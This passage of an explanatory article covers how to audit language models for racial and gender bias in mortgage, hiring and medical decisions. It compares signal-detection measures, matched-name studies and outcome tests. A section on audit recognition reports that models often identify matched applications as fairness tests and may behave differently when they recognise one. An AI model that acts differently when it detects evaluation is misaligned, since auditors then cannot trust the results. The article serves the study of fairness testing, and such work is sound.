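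The evidence for this sensitivity gap is weak. On the log-odds scale, the difference in the effect of credit score was 0.167 with a standard error of 0.115, which is not significant. It became significant (0.270, with a standard error of 0.122) only when the regression also included debt and loan size. The differences by debt and loan size were highly significant in the linear regression but not distinguishable from zero in the logistic one. Bowen and colleagues call the logistic results "qualitatively identical" to the linear ones, which is fair for the average penalty but not for the claim that weaker applicants face a larger one.

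Readers can't work out general strictness from the approval rates. A credit score of 640 does not make someone unqualified, and lenders had approved 92 percent of the original applications, so the files may include few people who fall short of a sensible standard.

### Comparing the mortgage results across models

The experiment also covered seven other models, with very different approval rates. The four with the largest gaps show why the first check matters:

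| Model | White approved | Black approved | Gap (points) | Difference in z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 74% | 42% | 31.9 | 0.85 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 74% | 9.8 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96% | 87% | 8.5 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 90% | 82% | 8.3 | 0.37 |

The 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo was almost four times as biased as GPT-4 Turbo when measured by the gap in approval rates, but about one and a half times as biased when measured in z units. Much of the remaining difference in the gaps comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo's stricter decisions. Claude 3 Opus had a slightly larger gap than GPT-4 Turbo but a smaller difference in z.

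Llama 3 8B approved every application, so its approval gap was zero. But the experiment also asked each model to choose an interest rate, and Llama 3 8B chose rates averaging 0.07 percentage points higher for Black applicants. Llama 3 70B approved 99 percent of both groups and chose rates 0.24 points higher. Because both models approved almost everyone, the difference could show up only in the interest rates.

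The figures for Claude 3 Opus also depend on how missing replies are counted. The model gave a usable reply to nearly all of the applications labeled white but to only 74 percent of those labeled Black, even after up to ten retries per request. The approval rates in the table exclude the missing replies. Counting them as denials lowers the Black approval rate from 74 to 55 percent and widens the gap from about 10 points to 29. Counting them as approvals narrows it to about 3. A reader who skipped the third check would miss what may be the largest disparity in the experiment.

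The way race was indicated also affected the approval gap. When GPT-4 Turbo was given a distinctively Black or white name instead of a stated race, the gap fell from 8.5 points to 1.3. Overall approval was about 91 percent in both experiments, so a change in general strictness cannot explain the drop. Audits that use names may therefore find a different-sized disparity from audits that state race.

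Changing the prompt also shows why an approval gap should be read alongside each group's approval rate. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to use no bias removed the gap, almost entirely by approving more Black applicants. Telling it to comply with fair-lending law cut the gap by about 6 points, but about 4 of those points came from approving fewer white applicants.

### A null result at moderate approval rates

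In a more recent audit, Vohra and Ravikiran found no reliable disparity. They tested two open-weight models (Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-397B), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra on hiring, lending and medical triage profiles from *AgentFairBench*. Each field had 12 profiles, each shown under 40 pairs of first and last names. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applicants four at a time. The whole study took 40,726 requests.

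The researchers wanted to check a result from a benchmark on charitable aid, in which models favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking them side by side. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups, across the three fields and three formats, was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring decisions, the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.5 points in one direction to 0.2 points in the other.

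The models answered "yes" for 56 percent of both the hiring and the lending files and 36 percent of the triage files, so a general ceiling or floor effect can't explain the null result. Only 0.4 percent of the replies were unusable after one retry, so dropping them is unlikely to have hidden a large disparity.

But a model can average 56 percent even when few applicants are close to the bar. If it always approved seven of the 12 profiles and always denied the other five, it would have about that average, and a small penalty on some names would not change any decision. The precision of the hiring result suggests that something like this happened. If 600 decisions about Black names and 600 about white names varied independently, each with a 56 percent chance of approval, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.9 points. The reported standard error is 0.17, so the files and models must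 have determined nearly every decision, leaving little variation for names to explain.

This happened either because the models ignored names even on close cases or because the test contained few cases close enough for names to matter. Approval rates for each profile and model would help show which. The ratings provide some evidence, because a name can raise a rating without changing any approval decision. In hiring, Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher than white names, with an interval of 0.002 to 0.092. That difference was not statistically significant after correction, but it makes a large hidden penalty against Black names unlikely, at least on these profiles.

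The applicants in this audit varied in merit, but the published results don't separate decisions about qualified applicants from decisions about unqualified ones. A reader can conclude that the criterion shift was small relative to the variation among the files, but can't estimate a sensitivity gap.

### Planted disparities

A null result is more convincing if the researchers show that they could have detected a disparity. One way is to plant a disparity of known size in the data and see whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with the triage rankings:

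| Planted disparity | Recovered disparity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably found the two larger disparities. Its estimates of the smaller ones were close to the right size, but their intervals included zero. The largest ranking disparity in the charitable-aid benchmark was 0.067 positions, so the test could miss an effect of the size in dispute. The researchers then added 12,000 ranked applications in hiring. This was enough to rule out a penalty of that size for Black names in hiring, but not in lending or triage.

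A planted disparity tests only the steps that come after it. Changing the recorded rankings tests the statistical analysis, but not whether the files are close enough to the bar for a biased model to treat them differently. For an approval audit, the auditor could run a second version of the model instructed to require stronger evidence from group B. If this version also shows no gap, the test files are probably too clear-cut to reveal bias. The auditor could then compare the criterion shift in the data with the one the instruction was meant to produce, though models may not follow such an instruction precisely, and some may refuse it.

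The project also accidentally produced a false disparity. When the researchers tried a reworded rating prompt on a smaller set of applications, those with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower. The method for choosing that set had assigned Black names to weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. Comparing the two wordings on the same applications reduced the effect to 0.01. Readers should check that both groups had the same files in every part of an audit, not just the main test.

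### Position effects and recognition of the audit

An audit's design can affect results as much as the applicants' group does. Applicants listed first in a set of four gained 0.11 ranking positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on rankings was 0.049. The difference was too uncertain to establish which effect was larger. An approval test that presents one application at a time has no list order, though it still has the order of answer options discussed earlier.

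Models may also behave differently if they recognize an audit. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had answered earlier and asked what the request was for. When a set of four profiles differed only in names that suggested race, models choosing from a list of purposes always picked a test of fairness or demographic bias. When they answered in their own words, they described 89 percent of these sets as fairness or bias tests.

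In other cases, the list of purposes seems to have suggested the answer. When profiles varied in quality, models picked the fairness test from the list for 70 percent of the sets that compared racial groups and 74 percent of the sets that did not. Their open-ended answers identified only 2 percent and 5 percent of these sets, respectively, as fairness tests.

For approvals, the results on single applications matter most. No model described a single application as a fairness test in its own words, but when choosing from the list, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave that answer for 96 percent of them and Claude Sonnet 5 for 10 percent. Models therefore seem less likely to recognize the test when they see matched applications one at a time than when they see them side by side. But a model's answer about a request's purpose is weak evidence of what influenced its original decision, so some null results may still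 have occurred because the model recognized the test.

### Matched mortgages with decision margins

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) reports more than the decisions from its mortgage audit. Tripathy and Buckmann created 1,500 pairs of applications, identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name. The pairs covered 20 ranges of credit score and 15 ranges of loan size relative to property value, and varied in income, loan amount and location.

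Gemma 3 12B approved 27.27 percent of the applications with white names and 27.13 percent of those with Black names. The decision changed in only 22 pairs, with 12 changes favoring the white name and 10 the Black name. The 95 percent interval for the gap is about −0.5 to +0.7 percentage points. At this approval rate, a gap in that range corresponds to a criterion shift of at most about 0.02, measured against the spread of all the files.

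The same 22 changes provide much less information about close cases. The ratio of white-favoring to Black-favoring changes was 1.2, but its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.5 to 3.1. A fairly strong preference could therefore exist among applicants near the bar without affecting the overall approval rate much.

Comparing decision margins helps because it uses every file, including those far from the bar. The margin is the model's score for "approve" minus its score for "deny", which equals the log-odds of approval when these are the only possible answers. Tripathy and Buckmann found no significant difference in margins by race at any credit score level, even though margins rose with credit scores above about 600. This is better evidence against a double standard than equal approval rates alone.

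It also gives some evidence about sensitivity. If the model had used credit scores less effectively for Black applicants, their margins would have risen less steeply as scores increased. To calculate d', a reader would still need to choose which applicants count as qualified and obtain the approval rates for qualified and unqualified applicants. The measure of general strictness would also depend on that choice.

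The software allowed only approval or denial, so the parity result does not rule out differences between groups in how often a model refuses to answer when a lender allows other replies. The researchers report similar parity in decisions and margins for Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B.

### Applications that lenders had denied

The mortgage audit by Agarwal and colleagues has much larger disparities but a different limitation. All of its 8,373 pairs began as real applications that a lender had denied. In each pair, one version kept the original neighborhood, where a minority group was concentrated, and the other used a mostly white neighborhood with a similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. The prompt gave the neighborhood's minority share as a percentage.

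Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7 percent of applications from Hispanic neighborhoods in New York and 34.0 percent of the same applications when they were moved to white neighborhoods. A version of Llama trained for finance denied 50.4 and 37.3 percent. Qwen2.5 7B had its largest significant gap for Black neighborhoods in New York, where it denied 68.7 percent of the originals and 62.5 percent of the moved versions. Mistral 7B showed almost no gap anywhere. These denial rates are far from 0 and 100 percent, so ceiling and floor effects are not the main difficulty in reading the results.

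If the lender's decision is the standard of merit, every applicant counts as unqualified, so there is no hit rate and d' cannot be estimated. In the New York example, the false-alarm rates for Llama 3.1 8B are 45.3 percent for Hispanic neighborhoods and 66.0 percent for white ones. Their z-transforms differ by 0.53, which equals the criterion shift plus half the sensitivity gap.

Several combinations of sensitivity (d') and criterion fit the audit's results. Llama might have the same d' for both neighborhoods and a criterion 0.53 higher for the Hispanic ones. It might instead have the same criterion for both and a d' 1.06 higher for the Hispanic neighborhoods, because it recognizes weak applications there more often. If its d' were 0.5 lower for those neighborhoods, its criterion would have to be 0.78 higher. The audit establishes that the neighborhood details affect decisions, but does not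 show which combination is responsible.

General strictness is also hard to judge because the lender may have had information that the model lacked. The prompt included income, debt, loan size and property value but no credit score, so the model could reasonably approve an application that the lender had denied for bad credit. This problem would remain even if the audit also included applications that lenders had approved.

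Approval rates also leave out the reasons for denial. When Llama 3.1 8B denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighborhood in New York, it gave an average of 2.46 reasons for the original and 2.27 for the white-neighborhood version. Mistral also tended to give more reasons for the minority-neighborhood versions, even though its approval rates were nearly equal.

### Why hiring audits disagree on direction

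Audits of language models in hiring disagree about which group benefits. Vohra and Ravikiran list some studies that found favoritism toward women and minorities and others that found penalties against minority applicants, although both tested one application at a time. These studies often differ in their models, résumés and names, so the cause of the disagreement is hard to isolate.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) removed several of those differences by giving 14 models the same task. The researchers used 6,006 real job postings and four pairs of invented candidates per posting, with identical education, work history, age and gender but different names. They asked the models for a "yes" or "no" on whether each candidate should get a phone screen, and excluded replies that contained neither word.

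GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, called back applicants with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. No later model significantly favored white-sounding names. Nine significantly favored Black-sounding names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, though two of those results were no longer significant after correcting for testing 14 models. In a separate comparison by gender, GPT-3.5 Turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while most later models favored women, by up to 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku.

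Differences in overall strictness could explain much of the variation in the size of the gaps. A difference of 0.075 in z produces a gap of three percentage points when a model calls back half of the candidates, but only 0.4 points when it calls back about 2 or 98 percent. In principle, all the later models could have a similar preference for Black-sounding names and differ mainly in how many people they call back.

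The changed decisions support caution about ranking models by their gaps:

| Model | Gap, white minus Black (points) | Pairs with different decisions | Share of those favoring the white name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12 | 1,396 | 68% |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | 547 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.01 | 3,643 | 40% |

Llama 3.1 8B's gap is more than four times as large as Gemma 4 31B's, but its decision changes are slightly less one-sided. Its gap is larger because its decision changed in about 15 percent of pairs, compared with 2 percent for Gemma. Either more candidates were close to Llama's bar, or its decisions varied more for reasons unrelated to race.

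The change in direction is harder to explain because, as shown earlier, a change in strictness can reverse which group is favored only if there is a sensitivity gap. Without such a gap, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the later models must differ in their criterion shifts.

A fairly small sensitivity gap would be enough to change which group is favored, even if no model applied a double standard. Suppose half of the candidates in each group are qualified, and every model has a d' of 1.18 for candidates with white-sounding names and 0.82 for those with Black-sounding names. Each model uses the same criterion for both groups. A strict model with a c of 1 would call back 19.8 percent of candidates with white-sounding names and 17.8 percent of those with Black-sounding names. A lenient model with a c of −1 would call back 80.2 and 82.2 percent, respectively.

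It is unknown whether this happened. Gao and colleagues suggest instead that later training first pushed models toward favoring minority names and then closer to neutrality. Both explanations are possible, but a single 2023 model is little evidence for a general change between generations. The researchers report each model's callback rate, which helps with comparisons of size, but they don't separate the results for qualified and unqualified candidates.

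Some audits may disagree less than they seem to. Qwen3.5-397B favored Black-sounding names by 1.04 points in the larger study but was one of the five models with no reliable disparity in the tests by Vohra and Ravikiran. Those tests included only 120 hiring decisions per racial group for each model, so a one-point gap would be about one decision. They also used 12 profiles, while the larger study used thousands of combinations of candidate and posting.

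Llama 3.1 8B is a clearer example of results that depend on the test. It favored Black-sounding names in the hiring study, showed parity between names in the mortgage study by Tripathy and Buckmann, and often penalized minority neighborhoods in the study by Agarwal and colleagues. If the criterion shift were constant, changes in overall strictness could not produce all three results. The studies differed in the kind of decision, how they indicated group membership, and the prompt, and any of these differences could have changed the criterion shift.

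To find out how much strictness contributes, researchers could run several models on the same matched applications, from candidates labeled in advance as qualified or unqualified, using both a strict and a lenient prompt. If the models differ only in strictness, their approval gaps will vary but their criterion shifts will agree. If a sensitivity gap is responsible, the models will approve qualified candidates less often and unqualified ones more often in the group with lower d', and that group's overall disadvantage may reverse under the lenient prompt. If the criterion shifts still differ between models at similar strictness, the models apply different double standards.

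The data from the study by Gao and colleagues might already provide part of the answer, because the candidates differ in grades, schools and work history. The researchers could divide the pairs into stronger and weaker candidates for each posting and publish the callbacks and changed decisions for each set. A model probably has a sensitivity gap if it favors white-sounding names among strong candidates and Black-sounding names among weak ones, and more likely has a criterion shift if it favors the same group's names in both sets.

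## Deciding whether a criterion shift is discrimination

An audit with matched applications can show that a model approves equally qualified applicants less often when their names belong to group B. Whether to call that discrimination depends partly on how the shift arises, which auditors cannot tell from the decisions, and partly on whether any difference between the groups could justify it.

### A higher bar or a lower reading

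The double-standard model from the first section has a d' of 2 for both groups and a criterion of 0.50 for group A and 0.71 for group B. As noted there, the model might be setting a higher bar for group B or marking down its applications. On a scale where group A's qualified applicants average 1, its unqualified applicants average −1 and its bar is 0.50, all of these fit group B's results:

| Explanation | Average reading, qualified | Average reading, unqualified | Bar | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
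|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher bar | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.71 | 61.5% | 4.4% |
| Lower reading | 0.79 | −1.21 | 0.50 | 61.5% | 4.4% |
| Some of each | 0.90 | −1.10 | 0.61 | 61.5% | 4.4% |

The decisions depend only on the distance from each curve to the bar, and those distances are the same in every row, so more data of the same kind would not tell the rows apart. Asking for ratings would not help either. It adds more bars, but marking down every application has the same effect as raising all the bars together.

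Psychologists have often missed that a shift in the criterion, c, can come from a change in perception and not only from a change in strategy. Witt, Taylor and colleagues, in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, simulated ten observers looking at the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line seems longer or shorter depending on which way the tails at its ends point. The simulation changed the perceived length and kept the observers' cutoff at 6 centimeters, yet the illusion changed c but not d'. Anyone who treated c as a measure of the observers' strategy would have wrongly concluded that the lines looked the same to them.

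Singmann and Kellen (2014), in *Concerns with the SDT approach to causal conditional reasoning*, found the same problem in experiments where people judge valid and invalid arguments with believable or unbelievable content. This design is much like having qualified and unqualified applicants from two groups. The researchers they criticize had concluded that believability changed people's bar for accepting an argument. To reach that conclusion, they had to assume that believability does not affect how strong an invalid argument seems. An auditor who says that a model "holds group B to a higher bar" makes a similar assumption about unqualified applicants.

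Applicants lose the same approvals whatever caused the criterion shift, so an auditor can report the shift without determining the cause. The cause matters more to someone trying to explain or repair the model.

### Diffusion modelling

In people, response times provide some of the missing information. The diffusion decision model treats a decision as a running total of evidence that starts between two boundaries, one for accepting and one for rejecting, and moves until it reaches one of them. Favoritism can start the total closer to the "accept" boundary. It can also bias the drift rate, the average speed and direction of the evidence, toward "accept". A closer start matters most in quick decisions, while a biased drift rate continues to act in slow ones, so the two produce different patterns of response times.

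Axt and Johnson fitted this model to the Judgment Bias Task, using 3,303 people from earlier experiments and 1,408 from a new one. In the earlier data, the starting point was 0.493 for more attractive applicants and 0.483 for less attractive ones, on a scale from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept). The drift rates were 0.07 and 0.02. At speeds typical of the task, the difference in starting point adds about one percentage point to the chance of acceptance, and the difference in drift rate adds about three. Both effects appeared again in the new experiment. Most of the favoritism therefore seems to have arisen while people were weighing the application.

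That still leaves some ambiguity, because participants may have treated attractiveness as a qualification, or an attractive face may have made the same grades look better. A higher drift rate could even mean that people needed less from each piece of evidence before counting it in the applicant's favor, which would raise the original problem again for each piece. The model also had only 16 decisions per person for each combination of attractiveness and merit, and it fit imperfectly, underestimating how long people took when they made errors.

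A language model that answers in one word has no comparable response time, because it does much the same computation for an easy file as for a hard one. If the model writes out its reasoning, the length of that reasoning might serve as a substitute, but written reasoning may not behave like accumulating evidence.

An auditor needs to measure how the model interprets a file without relying on the approval decision. *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* argues that in people, too, a changed criterion and changed evidence are equally valid explanations unless the internal state is measured directly. *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts* reaches a similar conclusion about simple two-choice tasks with animals.

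With an open-weight model, the auditor could find a direction in the activations that tracks merit, using applications that don't indicate the applicant's group. They could then add names to the same applications and see whether the activations move along that direction. If they move far enough to account for the criterion shift, the name is probably changing how the model assesses the applicant's merit. The auditor should look for this direction while the model is doing something other than approving applications, such as summarizing them. Otherwise the direction may just track the model's upcoming "yes" or "no", like the one Dong and colleagues used for steering.

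An easier test is to withhold the name until the model has scored the file. The model then sees the name alongside its own score and decides. If decisions still differ by group at the same score, that suggests the model applies a different threshold to each group, though it could also have reconsidered the file after seeing the name. In people, Axt and Johnson found that delaying the photograph by half a second or a second did not remove the starting bias in favor of one group.

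### Unequal base rates

Someone may defend a criterion shift on grounds of accuracy. If a smaller share of group B's applicants than of group A's is qualified, a decision-maker makes the fewest errors by requiring stronger evidence from group B.

The argument follows from treating the decision as an inference about which kind of applicant produced the evidence, which is how *Modelling decision-making biases* describes signal detection. Let q be the share of a group's applicants who are qualified, and let x be the strength of an application, measured from the midpoint between the curves. Then:

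odds of being qualified = q/(1 − q) × e^(d' × x)

If wrong approvals and wrong denials are equally costly, the best policy is to approve whenever these odds exceed 1. Solving for x gives the formula used earlier for prompts that state a base rate:

best c = ln((1 − q)/q) ÷ d'

Take a d' of 2 for both groups, with 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B qualified:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
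| Best c | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Qualified applicants approved | 88.5% | 78.7% |
| Unqualified applicants approved | 21.3% | 11.5% |
| All applicants approved | 61.6% | 38.4% |
| Correct decisions | 84.6% | 84.6% |

The criterion shift is 0.41, yet in either group an applicant exactly at the bar has a 50 percent chance of being qualified. The decision-maker therefore applies a double standard to the strength of the file but a single standard to the probability of being qualified.

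A criterion of zero for everyone would make 84.1 percent of decisions correct. Using group membership prevents only about five more errors in every thousand decisions. The decision-maker then turns down 21.3 percent of group B's qualified applicants and 11.5 percent of group A's, compared with 15.9 percent of each under the single criterion. The gain in accuracy is larger when the files contain less information about merit. At a d' of 1, the best criterion shift doubles to 0.81 and prevents about 14 errors in every thousand decisions.

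This defense fails in a matched test, because both groups submit the same files and so have the same share of qualified applicants. Applying the two criteria above to a test where half of each group is qualified would lower accuracy from 84.1 to 83.6 percent. A model might still be following base rates it learned elsewhere. To check, the auditor can rerun the test with a statement that equal shares of both groups are qualified. If the shift disappears, assumed base rates are a plausible cause. If it remains, the evidence is weaker, since Laubrock's experiments show that models do not reliably follow such statements.

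### Accurate inference or unequal treatment

Economists call it statistical discrimination when a decision-maker uses group averages to judge individuals. They distinguish it from taste-based discrimination, in which the decision-maker applies a different probability threshold to each group. The case for accepting statistical discrimination is that it treats equal risks equally. A lender that ignores a real difference in repayment between groups will misjudge some borrowers, and a loan that someone cannot repay may hurt the borrower as well as the lender.

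The first objection to shifting the criterion to reflect group base rates is that two people who submit the same loan file can get different decisions because of how other members of their groups have behaved. The base rates may also result from earlier discrimination or from disputed merit labels. Expecting discrimination can also make a group harder to judge. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* suggests that innocent drivers who expect unfair treatment may act as nervously as guilty ones.

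US law largely supports treating two people with the same file alike, whatever their group. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) explains that courts have read the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as prohibiting two kinds of conduct. Disparate treatment means intentionally basing a decision on a protected characteristic such as race or gender, and a lender cannot defend it on the grounds that the characteristic predicts default. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that produces a disparity. The lender can justify such a practice only by showing that it is connected to creditworthiness. Police officers are similarly restricted from using race to decide whom to search, except in narrow circumstances such as when they have a specific description of a suspect.

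The rule against disparate impact may be less secure than it was in 2025. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion on employment law, discussed earlier, rejected liability for unequal effects alone, though it concerned a different statute. It is also unclear how a definition based on intent applies to a language model that reacts to a name without being asked to.

A criterion shift on matched applications is closer to disparate treatment than to disparate impact, because the applications differ only in what signals group membership. An auditor can reasonably call it unequal treatment whether the model applies a stricter threshold to one group or rates that group's applications lower. Proving a legal violation would require evidence beyond the audit.

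### How much reliance the evidence warrants

Anyone who defends a shift as accurate inference must also show that it is about the right size. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, tested this for proxies, which are details that differ between groups, in cases where the group itself is never mentioned. They gave four models pairs of simulated patients, each described by numbers with clinical-sounding labels, and asked which patient should have priority. Some numbers always predicted the patient's risk, while the proxies varied with a hidden group and predicted it only as much as the researchers chose.

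To measure a model's reliance, they replaced one patient's proxies with the values that patient would have had in the other group, and recorded how much the chance of being chosen changed. They compared the model's reliance with that of two references, the rule that had generated the risks and a Bayesian regression fitted to the same 80 examples the model saw. More reliance than the reference is an excess, and less is a shortfall. If the interval for the difference includes zero, the verdict is "no resolved difference".

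When the proxies predicted nothing, the regression's average reliance was zero, but the models' was 21 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 25 for Qwen3.7-max and 29 for GPT-5.6 Terra. As the researchers made the proxies more informative, the regression's reliance rose to 23 points, while the models' reliance hardly changed. DeepSeek's reliance was 24 points when the evidence justified none, and 21 points when the evidence justified 23. The first is almost entirely unjustified and the second is about right, but an audit that recorded only how often the choice changed would produce nearly the same result for both.

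Sonnet also relied on informative proxies 10 to 12 points less than the true rule did when it had no examples and the researchers gave the same numbers neighborhood and occupation labels. The labels' meaning may explain part of this shortfall, since a higher "community health index" suggests less need for care.

Sonnet and Qwen also relied less on uninformative proxies when the same categories were labeled with arbitrary letter codes instead of "level 1" to "level 4". Sonnet's reliance fell from 8.6 points to −1.5, and Qwen's fell from 26.8 to 10.1. An auditor can try the same relabeling with any ordered field that tracks group membership, such as an income band.

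Ranking accuracy did not show which models were overusing the proxies. Sonnet was the only model tested on real hospital records, where swapping insurance type and admission source had almost no effect on average. But when the researchers changed one patient's insurer from Blue Cross to Medicaid, under a rule they had set to warrant a 10.4-point change, Sonnet's choices moved by 40.3 points.

The study used rankings of patients, so it does not measure an approval bar, and its results for proxies may not carry over to names. But it weakens any assumption that a model uses group-linked information in line with what that information predicts.

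An auditor of approval decisions can make a similar comparison by solving the best-c formula for the share of applicants who are qualified. In the worked example with 800 decisions, the criteria of −0.08 and 0.10 would be the most accurate if 53 percent of group A's applicants and 46 percent of group B's were qualified. If good data show no such difference among the lender's actual applicants, accuracy cannot explain the shift. If the difference is real, the size of the shift is defensible as prediction, although the legal objection remains.

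### Outcome tests and infra-marginality

Researchers who study real decisions usually have no labeled applications, so many look at what happens afterward. In the 1950s, the economist Gary Becker proposed what is now called the outcome test. If a bank's loans to group B are repaid more often than its loans to group A, the bank has probably been approving only unusually safe applicants from group B.

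But as an earlier example showed, repayment rates can differ even when a bank applies the same bar to everyone, because the average depends on people far above the bar as well as those close to it. This is called the problem of infra-marginality. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* gives a policing example in which white drivers have either a 1 or a 75 percent chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers either a 1 or a 50 percent chance. If officers search everyone above 10 percent, they will find contraband in 75 percent of searches of white drivers and 50 percent of searches of Black drivers, and the outcome test will wrongly indicate discrimination against Black drivers.

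The same study introduced the threshold test, which estimates the bars directly. For each race in each police department, it fits a curve of probabilities and a search threshold. That requires three unknowns (the curve's average, its spread and the threshold) but the data supply only a search rate and a success rate. To make up the difference, the study assumes that each curve combines one component for the driver's race with another for the department, and it pools information across departments. The results for 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina were:

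| Drivers | Searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

In Raleigh, searches of Black drivers succeeded more often than searches of white drivers (16 percent against 13), so an outcome test would have indicated bias against white drivers. The threshold test estimated the search threshold at 6 percent for Black drivers and 9 percent for white drivers, which means that officers searched Black drivers on weaker evidence. Officers there more often reported seeing suspected contraband when they stopped Black drivers, which may have made it easier to tell who was carrying it and so given them higher sensitivity, in signal detection terms, for Black drivers.

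The threshold test's weakness is that it depends on the assumed curves. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, which shares an author with the earlier study, describes the test's estimates as sensitive to the exact form of the model and not determined by the data alone. The newer study proposes a robust outcome test that needs only two comparisons. In lending, this test indicates discrimination against group B when that group has both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate.

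The test assumes that one group is consistently stronger, meaning that as the estimated chance of repayment rises, group B's share of the applicants at that level either keeps rising or keeps falling. If group B is the stronger group, an equal bar would give it an approval rate at least as high as group A's, so a lower approval rate means it faced a higher bar. If group B is the weaker group, an equal bar would give its borrowers a repayment rate no higher than group A's, so a higher repayment rate also means it faced a higher bar. When group B has both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate, the researcher can therefore conclude that it faced a higher bar without knowing which group is stronger.

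The test gives sensible results when applied to the two models from the first section, with "qualified" in place of "repaid". Of the applicants approved from group A, 91 percent are qualified. For group B, the figure is 93 percent under the double-standard model and 76 percent under the poor-reading model. Both models approve fewer people from group B, so the test indicates discrimination by the double-standard model and is inconclusive about the poor-reading one.

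A sensitivity gap can still make the test give a wrong result. In the study's counterexample, a lender applies the same 50 percent bar to everyone but can judge one group's applicants more precisely. That group gets fewer loans (38 percent against 50) and repays more often (67 percent against 62), so the test wrongly indicates discrimination. In simulations based on data from lending, education and criminal justice, the test was nearly always right when it indicated discrimination. Among 56 California police agencies, it indicated discrimination against Black people in searches at 33 and against Hispanic people at 32, but it does not measure how large a double standard is.

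### An audit of real loans

Coots and colleagues applied the logic of the outcome test to about 80,000 personal loans made in 2019 by a US fintech platform that set interest rates with a conventional machine learning system. They compared profits rather than default rates to avoid the problem of infra-marginality. A lender that prices risk correctly should earn about the same return on every group's loans, even if some groups default more often.

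Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 percent a year, compared with between 8.3 and 8.8 percent for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women returned 9.1 percent and loans to men 8.3 percent. Black borrowers and men had therefore paid too little for their actual risk, and women too much. The lender's attitude to risk could not explain these gaps, because the lender aimed for higher returns on riskier loans and its targets for Black borrowers and men were among the highest. A simulation in which every approved applicant accepted the first offer produced the same pattern, so differences in how much borrowers shopped around probably did not cause it.

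The platform's system did not use race or gender, so it could not have set a separate threshold for each group. More likely, its risk estimates were skewed for some groups. The lender withheld its risk scores, but Coots and colleagues built their own model from the same variables. Their model underestimated default among Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it among women.

Adding estimates of race and gender to the model corrected these errors. It would also have lowered approval rates by 3 points for Black applicants and raised them by 1.5 points for women. Overall accuracy barely changed, with the area under the ROC curve rising from 0.665 to 0.667. The researchers say that a lender using the corrected model would break fair-lending law by treating people differently by race and gender. The uncorrected model could also be unlawful, as a form of disparate impact.

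A matched audit would have missed the problem, because changing the name on an application cannot affect a system that ignores names and group membership. The audit would have found a criterion shift of zero. Yet when merit is judged by repayment, the same system is too lenient toward one group and too strict toward another. An auditor should say whether the criterion shift measures the effect of changing the name or the difference in strictness relative to repayment.

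The audit is limited because the researchers inferred race and gender from names and addresses, and because they studied prices, not approvals. A lender could refuse minority applicants at random, offer fair terms to the rest, and still pass a comparison of profits.

### When equal approval rates are the wrong goal

In some decisions, the groups should have different approval rates. Health insurers use prior authorization to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it, and the medical criteria can properly depend on age or sex. For this reason, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, reject equal approval rates as a goal. They work for Anterior, which makes the system. It uses language models to recommend either approving a request or passing it to a person.

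The researchers compared the system's recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases and treated differences in error rates of up to five percentage points as negligible. The error rate was 5.8 percent for women and 6.3 percent for men, and differences by age and type of insurance were also small. Only 920 cases included the patient's race, and the researchers call the comparison by race inconclusive.

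Selvaraj and colleagues have a sound reason for rejecting equal approval rates, but their replacement can hide a double standard because it combines wrong approvals with unnecessary escalations. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases, half of which should be approved. For group A, the system wrongly approves 50 cases and needlessly escalates 10. For group B, it wrongly approves 10 and needlessly escalates 50. Each group has an overall error rate of 6 percent and a d' of 3.3, but the criterion is −0.39 for group A and 0.39 for group B. Selvaraj and colleagues recorded which kind of error occurred in each case, so they could calculate the criterion shift from their existing data. The result would still depend on the nurses' decisions being unbiased.

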